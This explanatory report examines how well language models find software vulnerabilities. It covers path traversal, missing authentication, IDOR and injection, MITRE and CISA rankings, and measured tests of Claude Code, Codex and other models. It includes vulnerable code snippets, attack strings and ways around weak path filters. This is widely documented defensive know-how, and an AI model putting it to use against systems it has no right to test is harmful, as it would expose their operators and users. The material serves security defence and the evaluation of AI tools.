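# Which security vulnerabilities language models find and which they miss

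## What makes a security flaw simple or subtle?

People who use language models to search software for security vulnerabilities often claim that the models find simple flaws but miss subtler ones. Simple flaws include a download page that serves files from outside its folder and an administrative page that opens without a login. Finding a subtler flaw requires combining facts from distant parts of a program or knowing an unwritten rule.

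A typical version of this claim comes from an undated talk write-up by DC416, a security meetup group. The speaker had spent a year running models on production code at the brokerage Robinhood and on open-source projects. In his experience, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which a model reads and edits code, takes two or three minutes to find a dangerous call such as `pickle.loads` (a Python function that can run an attacker's code if the attacker supplies its input) in 10,000 lines. It missed a flaw in Helm, a program that installs software on clusters of servers. The flaw let an attacker make Helm overwrite the victim's shell start-up script, and the attacker's input passed through about 20 layers of code before reaching that write. This example illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it, because it is one practitioner's account of one flaw whose location he already knew.

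### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and CWEs

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public register of vulnerabilities, count any behaviour that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the policy need not be written down. This definition leaves room for judgement. Under the same rules, the organisations that register vulnerabilities should normally treat an insecure default setting as one, but may decline if the default is well documented and widely known. Two products can therefore behave identically while only one has a registered vulnerability, depending on what the makers told their users.

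A CVE is the public identifier of one vulnerability in one product. A CWE is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Thousands of CVEs can share one CWE because the same kind of mistake can occur in many programs.

### Two simple flaws

The first example is path traversal, CWE-22 in the catalogue: a flaw that lets a user-supplied file name reach files outside the intended folder. The following Python code serves downloads from a website. (An address at which a web application accepts requests, like `/download` here, is an endpoint.)

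```python
@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.join("/srv/files", name)
    return send_file(path)
```

The programmer expects a name like `report.pdf`. If a visitor sends `../../etc/passwd` instead, the path becomes `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` moves up one folder, so the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Unix machine. Sending `/etc/passwd` directly also works, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the first part of the path when the second is an absolute path. MITRE's *CWE-22* illustrates this mistake with nearly the same code.

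The repair works out where the path really leads and then checks that the result is still inside the folder:

```python
BASE = os.path.realpath("/srv/files")

@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([BASE, path]) != BASE:
        abort(404)
    return send_file(path)
```

To spot the original flaw, a reader must see that `name` comes from the visitor, that it determines which file is used, and that nothing in between restricts it. All of this is visible in three consecutive lines, and any introduction to web security covers the rule against using unrestricted input to select a file.

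The second example is missing authentication, CWE-306. Authentication means establishing who is calling.

```python
@app.post("/admin/delete-user")
def delete_user():
    db.delete_user(request.form["user_id"])
    return "deleted"
```

Anyone on the internet who sends a request to this address can delete any account. The repaired version adds two checks:

```python
@app.post("/admin/delete-user")
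def delete_user():
    user = current_user()
    if user is None:
        abort(401)        # authentication: who is calling?
    if not user.is_admin:
        abort(403)        # authorization: may this caller do this?
    db.delete_user(request.form["user_id"])
    return "deleted"
```

The second check is authorization, which determines whether a known caller may perform a given action on a given object. Without it, any customer with an account could delete every other customer's account.

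Here the reader has to notice that the function has no login check. The address and the function's name make that easy, since only an administrator should be able to delete users. But the reader can't tell from the four flawed lines alone whether the function is unprotected. Another file may run a login check on every address that begins with `/admin`, or the web server in front of the application may do so from its own configuration. Leaving out a login check is also often correct. The download function above has none, and it needs none if its files are public.

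The two stock examples of a "simple" flaw, path traversal and missing authentication, are not equally simple, and MITRE's ratings of conventional tools reflect this difference. MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis (programs that examine code without running it) as "High" for path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-306* rates it as only "Limited" for missing authentication, because tools have trouble recognising custom login schemes and raise false alarms about functions that the designers left open on purpose. These ratings predate any serious use of language models to find flaws and may not apply to them.

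### Four more classes

One class of flaw arises when a program authenticates users but doesn't check what they are authorized to access. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization, a bulletin board correctly checks the user's password and then displays any private message the user requests by number, including messages to other people. Security testers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The caller can reach someone else's object by changing an identifier, because the program never checks ownership.

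Injection occurs when a user's text becomes part of a command that another component interprets. The best-known form is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a program builds a query by joining `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '`, the visitor's text and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition always true and gets every row in the table. The same mistake also exposes operating-system commands and directory services. OWASP, a web security non-profit, writes that "the concept is identical among all interpreters" in a description reproduced in openIMIS's *OWASP A03:2021*.

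A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not. Such flaws mostly occur in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. A program may write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using memory after releasing it (a "use-after-free").

Business-logic flaws are harder to classify. MITRE's *CWE Grouping* for them covers problems that can be distinguished from legitimate behaviour only by someone who knows the rules of the business. O'Reilly's *Chapter 18. Business Logic Vulnerabilities* gives the example of an airline rule that passengers may cancel only up to 24 hours ahead. If the airline's site accepts later cancellations, the airline loses money even though every line of code may be technically sound. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, an older text, describes a case closer to ordinary security, in which an attacker skips the second step of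 a three-step login. It states categorically that scanners cannot detect business-logic flaws. MITRE is more cautious and notes that many of these flaws are instances of familiar weaknesses in access control, input checking or the order of operations.

### Three measures of subtlety

"Subtle" runs together at least three properties, and they do not always occur together.

One factor is how much code someone must read together to find the flaw. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasts localised flaws, which simple pattern matching can find, with those that involve complex business logic or many changes of state between components. Another factor is whether the flaw depends on the order of events. In a use-after-free, the function that releases the memory and the function that uses it can each be correct in isolation. The mistake is that the first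 can run before the second has finished, so finding it means working through the different orders in which the program's operations could run.

Another factor is whether the broken rule is public. Thousands of articles, bug reports and code fixes explain that a program must not let visitors choose file paths, and a model has seen many of them in training. CSET argues that language models are well suited to finding such flaws because most reported vulnerabilities are variants of known patterns, and models generalise from known patterns. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how models work rather than on a test. Training data cannot help with the airline's 24-hour rule, which a model would have to find in the documentation or infer from the rest of the program. Inference is sometimes possible. For example, if nineteen endpoints check who owns a record and a twentieth does not, the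 twentieth is suspicious. Claude Code did something similar in Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), a test by a company that sells code-scanning tools. It suggested credible fixes for IDOR flaws by copying permission checks that the application already used elsewhere.

The last property is whether a failure produces a signal that software can detect. Memory-safety flaws often crash the program, and a memory checker (software that watches every read and write while the program runs) catches most of those that don't. A model can therefore guess wrongly many times, because the software around it can automatically discard every guess that doesn't produce a crash. An IDOR produces no such signal. The server returns another customer's invoice exactly as it would return one's own, so detecting the flaw requires knowing whose invoice it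 is. Semgrep's researchers ran into this when they reviewed the agents' findings. Many IDOR reports looked right on reading, but the team had to test most of them on a running application, and a good number proved false.

The table places typical cases of six classes on the three measures.

| Class | Code to read together | The broken rule | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path traversal | Often one function | Widely documented | None by itself, but a tester can request a known file and see whether it comes back |
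| Missing authentication | One function, plus any central login settings | Widely documented, though each application decides which functions are open | Silent: the request succeeds |
| SQL injection | From one function to many files | Widely documented | Sometimes a database error, otherwise silent |
| Memory-safety flaw | From one function to long sequences of program states | Widely documented | Often a crash, especially under a memory checker |
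| IDOR | The endpoint, the data it returns and any ownership checks elsewhere | The principle is public; who owns what is particular to the application | Silent |
| Business-logic flaw | Often a whole process over several requests | Particular to the application | Silent |

SQL injection can be simple by one measure and subtle by another. The rule for preventing it is among the best known in the field, but a visitor's text may pass through many functions before it reaches the query. In Semgrep's test, Claude Code's SQL injection reports were real less often than its IDOR reports. Semgrep attributed this to the difficulty of following data across functions and files. For that model and that class of flaw, this difficulty seems to have outweighed any advantage from the rule being well known.

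The class names are also too broad to serve as grades of difficulty. Path traversal includes both the download function above and code whose author knew about the danger and wrote a filter that almost works. MITRE lists several such filters. One deletes only the first `../` from the name, so `../../../etc/passwd` becomes `../../etc/passwd`. Another accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/`, including `/safe_dir/../important.dat`, which leads outside that directory. A third deletes every `../` in a single pass, which turns `.../...//` into `../`. In each case the code is short and visibly contains a check, so a reader who only looks for a check will miss the flaw. To find it, the reader has to work out how the filter handles a malicious path.

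Other path traversal flaws are hard to spot because of where the file name comes from. MITRE's list includes a real flaw in a tool for managing language models, which built a file path from a value sent by a model registry (a server from which users fetch models). No visitor typed the value, so a reader would notice the flaw only by considering that the registry might be hostile. Missing authentication can also be subtle. MITRE describes programs that check the login on one network port and then open a second port, assuming that only the user who has just logged in will connect to it. A detection rate for "path traversal" or "missing authentication" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test code contained simple or subtle cases.

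### How models search, and what they compete with

The simplest way to use a model is to paste a piece of code into a prompt and ask whether it is vulnerable. The prompt then contains only that fragment, which is enough to judge the download function but not `delete_user`, because a login check may exist elsewhere. Early research used this method, without tools or running the code, and CSET reports that the models of that time reported flaws that didn't exist and failed to follow complicated control flow (the order in which the parts of a program run). Later models that reason at length before answering did much better.

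An agent is a model with tools for listing, searching and opening files, and it chooses which files to read in a repository (the complete source code of a project). Semgrep ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex this way on eleven open-source Python web applications, with one short prompt for each class of flaw. In each prompt, Semgrep told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of that class and asked it to find them all. That wording presupposes that the flaws exist, which may well have encouraged false alarms. Unlike a model given a pasted fragment, an agent may also miss a flaw because it never opens the file that contains it.

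A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model reads, which tools it has and how its findings are checked. Some harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, are general-purpose, while others are built specifically for finding vulnerabilities. The speaker in the DC416 write-up divided the Helm job among three agents. The first traced data from a chosen entry point, the second worked out how an attacker might abuse what the first had found, and the third looked for the actual vulnerability. The first two correctly identified the file write and how it could be abused, but the system still missed the last step. A trace from one entry point cost about $5 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models.

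Two older techniques do the same work without a language model. Rule-based static analysis uses data-flow tracking, which follows a user-supplied value through a program to an operation where it could do harm. A person writes rules that mark `request.args` as a source of untrusted data, `send_file` as a dangerous destination (a "sink") and certain functions as adequate checks. The tool then reports every route from source to sink that doesn't pass through a check. It covers all the code it can parse and gives the same answer each time. But it can only apply the rules it has, so it may raise an alarm about code that a home-made filter already protects, and it can't detect violations of a business rule that nobody encoded.

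Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. It requires no understanding of the code, and a crash is good evidence of a real fault, but it finds only flaws that cause a visible failure. Language models increasingly run fuzzers. CSET describes agents that write small test programs for a software library, run a fuzzer on them, read the results and adjust the next round. CSET adds that these agents are still bound by the fuzzer's limits and will not find business-logic flaws with it.

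Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never reaching an exploitable state. Any tool that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about some programs. CSET points out that adding AI does not remove this limit. The theorem does not determine how often a tool errs on the programs people actually write.

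### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a tool's reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws in a program that the tool reports. The claim that models miss subtle flaws is about recall. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws and a tool reports 50 findings, of which 10 are real. Its precision is 10/50, or 20 per cent, and its recall is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The developer who reads the reports discards 40 of them, and the tool has missed 10 flaws that an attacker could exploit.

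Some publications call precision the "true positive rate", which in statistics is another name for recall. Semgrep, for example, gives Claude Code a true positive rate of 14 per cent because 46 of its 330 reports were real. Semgrep could not calculate recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the eleven applications contain, so the figure is not evidence that Claude Code missed 86 per cent of them, as the statistical meaning would imply.

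## Why do so many reported vulnerabilities belong to simple classes?

Each year MITRE ranks the CWE classes behind newly reported vulnerabilities. The newest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), places missing authorization fourth, path traversal sixth and missing authentication twenty-first. The reports cluster in a few classes. MITRE's commentary on the runners-up (2025) puts the number of classes in the dataset at 571. *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the top 25 received 28,336 labels across 39,080 CVE records. One record can carry several labels, so these two figures don't give the exact share of reports that fall in the top 25.

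### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

The Top 25 ranks what people report. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

```
score = 100 × (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)
            × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)
```

Here *n* is the number of CVEs with a given class label and *s* is their average severity on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10. The minimum and maximum are those in the dataset. If two classes have the same average severity, the one with twice as many CVEs gets about twice the score.

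MITRE prints the number of exploited CVEs beside each class in the CWE Top 25, but its scoring formula does not take exploitation into account. Descriptions of the list often suggest that it does. *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the list as the most critical weaknesses that "adversaries exploit". *The CWE Top 25*, a guide from the vendor Xygeni, wrongly states that the ranking gives weight to known exploitation.

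CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV) records vulnerabilities that attackers have used against real targets. MITRE took the 182 CVEs in both KEV and its own dataset and ranked their classes with the same formula. The table combines that ranking, from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026), with the Top 25. The scores come from a Japanese news report on the Top 25, @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026).

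| Class | Rank among reported flaws | Score | Exploited CVEs (of 182) | Rank among exploited flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2 | 28.72 | 4 | Outside the top 10 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 4 | 13.28 | 0 | Outside the top 10 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 8.99 | 10 | 6 |
| Use-after-free (CWE-416) | 7 | 8.47 | 14 | 2 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | 7.85 | 20 | 1 |
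| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 21 | 3.47 | 11 | 4 |
| IDOR (CWE-639) | 24 | 2.62 | 0 | Outside the top 10 |

The exact order of the classes among exploited flaws means little. Missing authentication has only one more CVE than path traversal, and MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) warns that the ranks are highly sensitive to small changes in the data. But chance is unlikely to explain why missing authorization, the fourth most prominent class among reported flaws, is absent from the exploited list.

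MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) raises one possible explanation, that such attacks are hard to notice because the request looks legitimate to monitoring software that doesn't know the application's rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because MITRE expects the same difficulty with authentication, yet missing authentication ranks fourth.

Attackers' methods are probably part of the reason too. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) summarises a CISA review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for known flaws. Missing authentication suits these criminals because they can exploit it without an account, whereas exploiting a missing authorization check often requires logging in first.

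KEV is also incomplete. The security firm VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to KEV, according to *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026), written for Oligo, a company that sells protection for running software. The zero for missing authorization therefore means only that CISA had confirmed no case in this sample, and attackers may still exploit such flaws.

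The CISA review covers the whole catalogue instead of MITRE's sample of 182. According to Gale, it names six classes as the main drivers of real compromises, including path traversal, missing authentication and SQL injection, although SQL injection has only four CVEs in MITRE's sample. The review also found that 41.5 per cent of KEV entries belong to "stubborn weaknesses", classes that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. This figure doesn't measure how many exploited flaws are simple, because a class can persist without being simple. Memory-safety failures, for example, are among the recurring errors that CISA identified, according to Help Net Security.

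In 2007, MITRE proposed calling a flaw "unforgivable" if the mistake was well documented, the route of attack obvious and the exploit trivial. That standard is a better match for "simple". CISA judges that three of today's ten most common classes would have met it two decades ago.

The third well-known ranking, the OWASP Top 10, drew on more than 175,000 CVEs for its 2025 edition. It ranks broad categories of risk, each containing dozens of CWE classes, as Xygeni explains, so it doesn't show the order of individual classes such as path traversal and missing authentication.

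### One unsafe pattern in 1,756 projects

Programmers copy code, and they copy its flaws too. Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, measured this for one piece of path traversal code. The team, based mainly at Leiden University, studied a common way to serve files with Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. In outline, the pattern is:

```js
const pathname = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
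const file = path.join(process.cwd(), pathname);
fs.readFile(file, sendToVisitor);
```

This is the same mistake as in the Python download function: `join` resolves every `..`, and nothing checks where the path ends up.

The oldest copy the researchers found was a code snippet that someone had shared on GitHub in 2010. A developer commented in 2012 that it was vulnerable. Another raised the concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and found it safe. The same argument recurred in 2018.

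The researchers suspect that test tools misled the developers. Browsers usually remove `../` from an address before sending it, so a developer who types `http://localhost/../../flag.txt` actually requests `http://localhost/flag.txt`, and the attack appears to fail. An attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged. A flaw can therefore be simple, meaning local and well documented, while the people who use the code still believe it is safe.

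To find other copies, the team built an automated pipeline:

1. It searched GitHub for files containing keywords from the pattern. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the program kept adding less common words to divide the results into smaller sets.
2. It ran a rule-based static analyser on the files to discard those that did not seem vulnerable.
3. It tried to start each remaining project in an isolated container.
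4. It placed a file of random text outside the folder that the application should serve, then sent a series of attack requests. A project counted as vulnerable only if it returned that text.

The search produced 41,870 files from 40,546 projects. The analyser flagged 8,397 samples. The pipeline could start 4,489 of them, and the attack succeeded against 1,756. For 484 of these, the researchers could also crash the server by requesting a very large file. The median severity was 9.1 out of 10.

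The attack confirmed 1,756 vulnerable samples, only 39 per cent of the flagged samples that ran. This count is a minimum for the pattern, because another 3,908 flagged samples never started and some of them may be vulnerable. It doesn't estimate path traversal in general, because the team searched for only one pattern in one programming environment.

If each of the 1,756 projects with this pattern had received its own CVE, those CVEs would have equalled about 4.5 per cent of the number of records in MITRE's 2025 dataset. A class can therefore have a large count because one mistake was copied many times. Language models may now be adding to the copies, since Akhoundali and colleagues found that popular chatbots of the time produced the vulnerable pattern even when asked for secure code.

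### Unsafe defaults and repeated checks

Missing authentication has a different cause. Many web frameworks make a new endpoint public until the programmer adds a login check, so forgetting the check leaves a working page that anyone can use. If the framework required a login by default, forgetting to exempt a public page would lock visitors out, and somebody would soon complain.

Unsafe defaults also turned up in a study of code that models wrote. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori, a security company, had AI coding agents build 28 applications using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then scanned them with its own testing platform. Some applications followed a written specification, some came from a casual prompt, and some were rewrites of an old PHP program. The scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori removed duplicates, built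 working attacks to confirm the rest, and kept 434, or about 15 per application.

Exposed secrets accounted for almost half of the critical findings. They included default values of `SECRET_KEY`, which a web application uses to sign the tokens that show who has logged in. An attacker who knows the key can forge a token and impersonate any user. These default values appear in the quick-start templates that are common in the models' training data, and the application runs normally with them.

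SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, barely appeared. The models used safe methods of querying databases without being asked. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, attributes this to good documentation and to how little context these flaws require, since they can often be seen and fixed in a single line. This seems at odds with the Leiden finding that chatbots reproduce a well-known path traversal mistake. The difference may be that training data contains many examples of safe database queries, while the popular version of the Node.js file server is the vulnerable one, but neither study tested that explanation.

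IDOR made up 11 per cent of Theori's findings in the small builds and 28 per cent in the rewritten PHP program, a content-management system with hundreds of endpoints. The models handled the ownership check well when the rule was local, but sometimes missed it in the large application, where they had to apply it repeatedly.

An attacker needs only one missing check, and a large application is much more likely to have one than a small application written with equal care. If a programmer includes the right check at 99 out of every 100 endpoints, and each omission is independent, an application with 10 endpoints has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one check. With 300 endpoints, the chance is about 95 per cent, and the expected number of missing checks is three.

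Theori's figures fit this account but don't prove it. They are shares of findings, so the IDOR share would also rise if the large application had fewer flaws of other kinds. Unlike the small applications, the large one was a rewrite of old code, and some of its gaps could come from the original. The results also depend on what Theori's platform can detect.

Most importantly, the study measures the flaws that models introduce when writing code, not the flaws they find. A model might usually write safe database queries but still miss SQL injection in 20-year-old code. It might also omit an ownership check when writing an application but detect the missing check when asked to review the code.

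### Flaws that are cheap to find and prove

Simple flaws also dominate reports because reporting them takes little work. The Leiden pipeline needed a list of keywords, existing analysis rules and a set of standard attack requests. Proving the flaw was just as easy, since a server that returns the planted text has clearly served a file it should not have. To confirm a suspected IDOR, by contrast, a tester usually has to create two accounts, put data in one, request it from the other and establish that the second user had no right to see it.

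This difference affects the rankings. MITRE (2022) acknowledged that its data might over-represent certain programming languages, frameworks and detection methods. If a scanner for one class becomes popular, reports of that class will rise even if programmers make the mistake no more often.

Language models could now have the same effect on a larger scale. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 up to 18 September and cites a forecast of about 96,000 for the year. It attributes part of the acceleration to AI models that find vulnerabilities. If those models are better at finding simple classes, future rankings will contain more simple flaws partly because models are doing the searching. Citing the rankings as evidence that most flaws are simple would then be circular.

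### What the counts leave out

CVEs mostly describe flaws in products that many people install. A flaw in one bank's private website normally has no CVE, because the bank can repair its own site and nobody else needs to act. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that many vulnerabilities in custom-built software never receive a CVE.

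Access rules in those private systems are the most likely to be specific to one organisation. Authorization flaws also seem to be common there. Synack, a company that tests its customers' systems by attacking them, found authorization and permission problems more often than anything except cross-site scripting, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack's customers are not a random sample of organisations, but its results give some reason to doubt that authorization flaws are missing from MITRE's exploited top ten because they are rare.

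People also say that small hobby projects inflate the counts. The Leiden study makes this plausible, because the researchers found so many neglected projects that they eventually limited their reports to projects with more than five stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and a change within the past year. But a vulnerable hobby project adds to the statistics only if somebody requests a CVE for it, and the study did not measure how often that happens.

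The ranking of classes also depends on how flaws are labelled and counted. Summers says that people sometimes choose a class by the result of an attack instead of the mistake that allowed it. Until 2025, MITRE merged many specific classes into broader ones before ranking them. Under the new rules, CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 CVEs. Merging its subclasses into it would have raised the total to 633, which MITRE says would probably have kept it in the Top 25. One organisation also gave each flaw both a specific and a broader label. MITRE says this distorted the data "considerably", so it removed the broader labels. The rise of missing authorization from ninth place in 2024 to fourth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that programmers are forgetting more checks.

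Like "path traversal", the label "missing authorization" covers both easy and hard cases. A tester might need only a minute to discover that any logged-in customer can open an administrative page. It is harder to find the one endpoint out of 300 that returns private messages without checking that they belong to the requester. That second flaw is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which has its own class, CWE-639, so someone reporting it could reasonably choose either label.

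Splitting access-control flaws among several labels makes each class look smaller. Missing authorization, incorrect authorization, improper access control and IDOR have a combined score of about 24 in the 2025 edition. As a single class they would rank third, behind cross-site scripting and SQL injection, unless many records carry more than one of these labels.

### The OpenClaw reports

Reports about OpenClaw in early 2026 show several of these problems in one product. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs commands, handles files and sends messages on its user's computer, and its maintainers openly accept AI-generated code. Researchers published 104 vulnerabilities in it between 2 and 19 February, according to *Dangerous by Default* (2026), a post by SecDim, a company that teaches secure programming. SecDim counts 16 cases of path traversal, 16 of bypassed or missing authentication and 14 of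 operating-system command injection.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The five groups SecDim lists cover only 69 of the 104 vulnerabilities, and its post does not identify the reports in each group. SecDim also describes all 104 as CVEs in one place, but its table lists 104 advisories (published warnings about a flaw) and 28 CVEs. If the table is right, counting only CVEs would miss about three quarters of the reports.

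The groups also mix easy and hard cases. The authentication group includes a connection that requires no login and a failure to verify a cryptographic signature. The path traversal group includes "Zip Slip", where, as in the model-registry flaw, no visitor types the dangerous name. An archive contains file names such as `../../startup.sh`, and the program writes outside the intended folder when it unpacks the archive.

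SecDim attributes the burst to OpenClaw's design and rejects the idea that researchers just paid it more attention. It notes that LangChain and Ollama, two other popular AI projects, have had only about 20 and 15 CVEs over several years. However, it compares those CVEs with OpenClaw's advisories. OpenClaw has 28 CVEs, so the gap is smaller when CVEs are counted for all three projects, though OpenClaw accumulated its CVEs far faster. Design may well explain much of that, since a program that can run any command gives attackers more targets. But 23 of the reports appeared on a single day, which suggests that some of the burst reflects when people searched or when the maintainers published.

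### How far a tool for simple flaws would get

A tool that found every case of path traversal and missing authentication, and nothing else, would find 21 of the 182 exploited CVEs in MITRE's sample, or about 12 per cent, assuming no CVE carries both labels. It would be well worth running, because a single exploited flaw can give criminals access to thousands of organisations.

The tool would still miss most of the vulnerabilities attackers use. Three memory-safety classes in MITRE's exploited top ten (use-after-free, out-of-bounds writes and heap-based buffer overflows) account for 32 CVEs, and many such flaws are subtle. The tool would also catch fewer than 21 if it missed hard cases in its own two classes, such as a file-name filter that almost works.

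A model can produce a long list of confirmed findings and still miss subtle flaws. Finding copies of one well-known mistake could lead to hundreds of CVEs, some of which could matter a great deal to the people who run the affected software. But you couldn't tell from that number whether the model could find the one unprotected endpoint among 300.

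## How reliably do models find path traversal and missing authentication?

Language models often find path traversal and authentication flaws in real software, but not reliably, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program is safe. Most published tests measure precision, and fewer measure recall because testers would have to know in advance which flaws are there.

### How many reports are real

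Semgrep's 2025 test is a useful baseline because it gives results for each class of flaw. It used eleven applications containing more than 800,000 lines of Python. Claude Code (running Anthropic's Sonnet 4) and Codex (running OpenAI's o4-mini) each searched every application once for each of six classes. Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 of the tools' findings by hand.

| Class | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
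| --- | --- | --- |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |

(In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice.)

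All of these percentages are precision, the share of reports that were real. If models judged simple classes best, path traversal and authentication bypass should have the highest precision for both Codex and Claude Code. Codex roughly fits that pattern, since path traversal was its best class. Claude Code doesn't, because its reports of authentication bypass were real less often than its reports of IDOR or cross-site scripting. "Authentication bypass" is also broader than missing authentication, because it includes existing login checks that an attacker can get around.

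Claude Code's best result, on IDOR, seems to depend heavily on one application, where all ten of its IDOR reports were real. If those ten belong to the main run, as they appear to, only 3 of its 49 IDOR reports in the other ten applications were real, or about 6 per cent. A single badly protected application could also have raised Codex's path traversal result, which includes 8 real findings.

These models are old by now, and Semgrep gave them one short prompt and no means of filtering their own mistakes. GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company, later built a harness that does filter them. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the procedure:

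1. The model divides a repository into components. For each one it records the purpose, the points where outside input enters and the actions open to an ordinary user.
2. It suggests types of flaw that are likely in each component. The prompt tells it not to investigate them yet.
3. With a fresh context, so that it no longer has its earlier reasoning in front of it, the model checks each suggestion against the source code. It must give files, line numbers and a realistic attack, and the prompt tells it that finding nothing is acceptable.

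The researchers tested 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, using models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The models suggested 1,003 possible vulnerabilities and marked 139 as real. Removing duplicates left 91, which the researchers inspected by hand. They couldn't reproduce 20, set aside 52 because the impact was very limited, and judged 19 serious enough to report.

Of the 91 findings, 71 (78 per cent) described something real, but only 21 per cent were worth a maintainer's time. Both figures are higher than the 14 and 18 per cent that Semgrep measured for its two agents. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from the harness. The applications also differed, and the 91 findings exclude 864 suggestions that GitHub's model had made and then rejected.

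GitHub also gives results by class, but these need careful reading.

| Class | Suggestions | Marked as real by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDOR and other access control | 241 | 38 (15.8%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 (13.0%) |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 (16.5%) |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 (16.4%) |
| Business logic | 24 | 6 (25.0%) |
| SQL injection | 9 | 0 |

The percentage, which GitHub calls the "vulnerability rate", is the share of the model's guesses that the same model accepted on a closer look. It is neither precision nor recall, and GitHub doesn't break down the human check by class. A class could have a high rate because the model is good at finding it, because the initial guesses were cautious, or because the model accepts wrong guesses too often.

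GitHub concludes from this table that language models are particularly good at finding logic flaws, partly because of the 25 per cent rate for business logic. But that rate is based on 6 cases out of 24, and 4 cases would have made it about 17 per cent, the same as for authentication and path traversal. The large number of access-control findings is better evidence that models can find such flaws at all, although it also reflects the choice of applications with many users and permissions. The table shows no advantage for the supposedly simple classes, since the rates for path traversal, authentication and access control are within one percentage point of each other.

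### How many known flaws the models report

Semgrep could not measure recall, but its results give an upper limit. Codex found eight real path traversal flaws in the eleven applications and Claude Code reported five, so Claude Code missed at least three and its recall for path traversal was at most 5/8, or about 63 per cent. By the same reasoning, Codex missed at least one authentication bypass and at least 13 IDOR flaws. These figures assume that the reviewers counted each flaw once. The true recall could be much lower, because both agents may have missed the same flaws.

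A test with known flaws avoids this problem. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Each plugin had one published vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without an account. The researchers gave each model the full source code of each plugin with five different prompts, and repeated everything three times. One prompt was little more than "Find vuln." Two others included the correct vulnerability class. A finding counted only if it matched the published flaw in class, endpoint and parameter.

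The path traversal flaw was in FormGent, a form-building plugin with about 331,000 lines of PHP. The flaw let any visitor delete files on the server. Every model found it at least once. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it with all five prompts, including the one that gave no hint about what to look for.

This is the best direct evidence here that models find simple flaws. The models had to search a large program, not judge a preselected fragment. The task wasn't trivial for other tools, since Semgrep's free rule-based scanner, with its standard rules, found none of the four published flaws, even though MITRE rates static analysis highly for path traversal.

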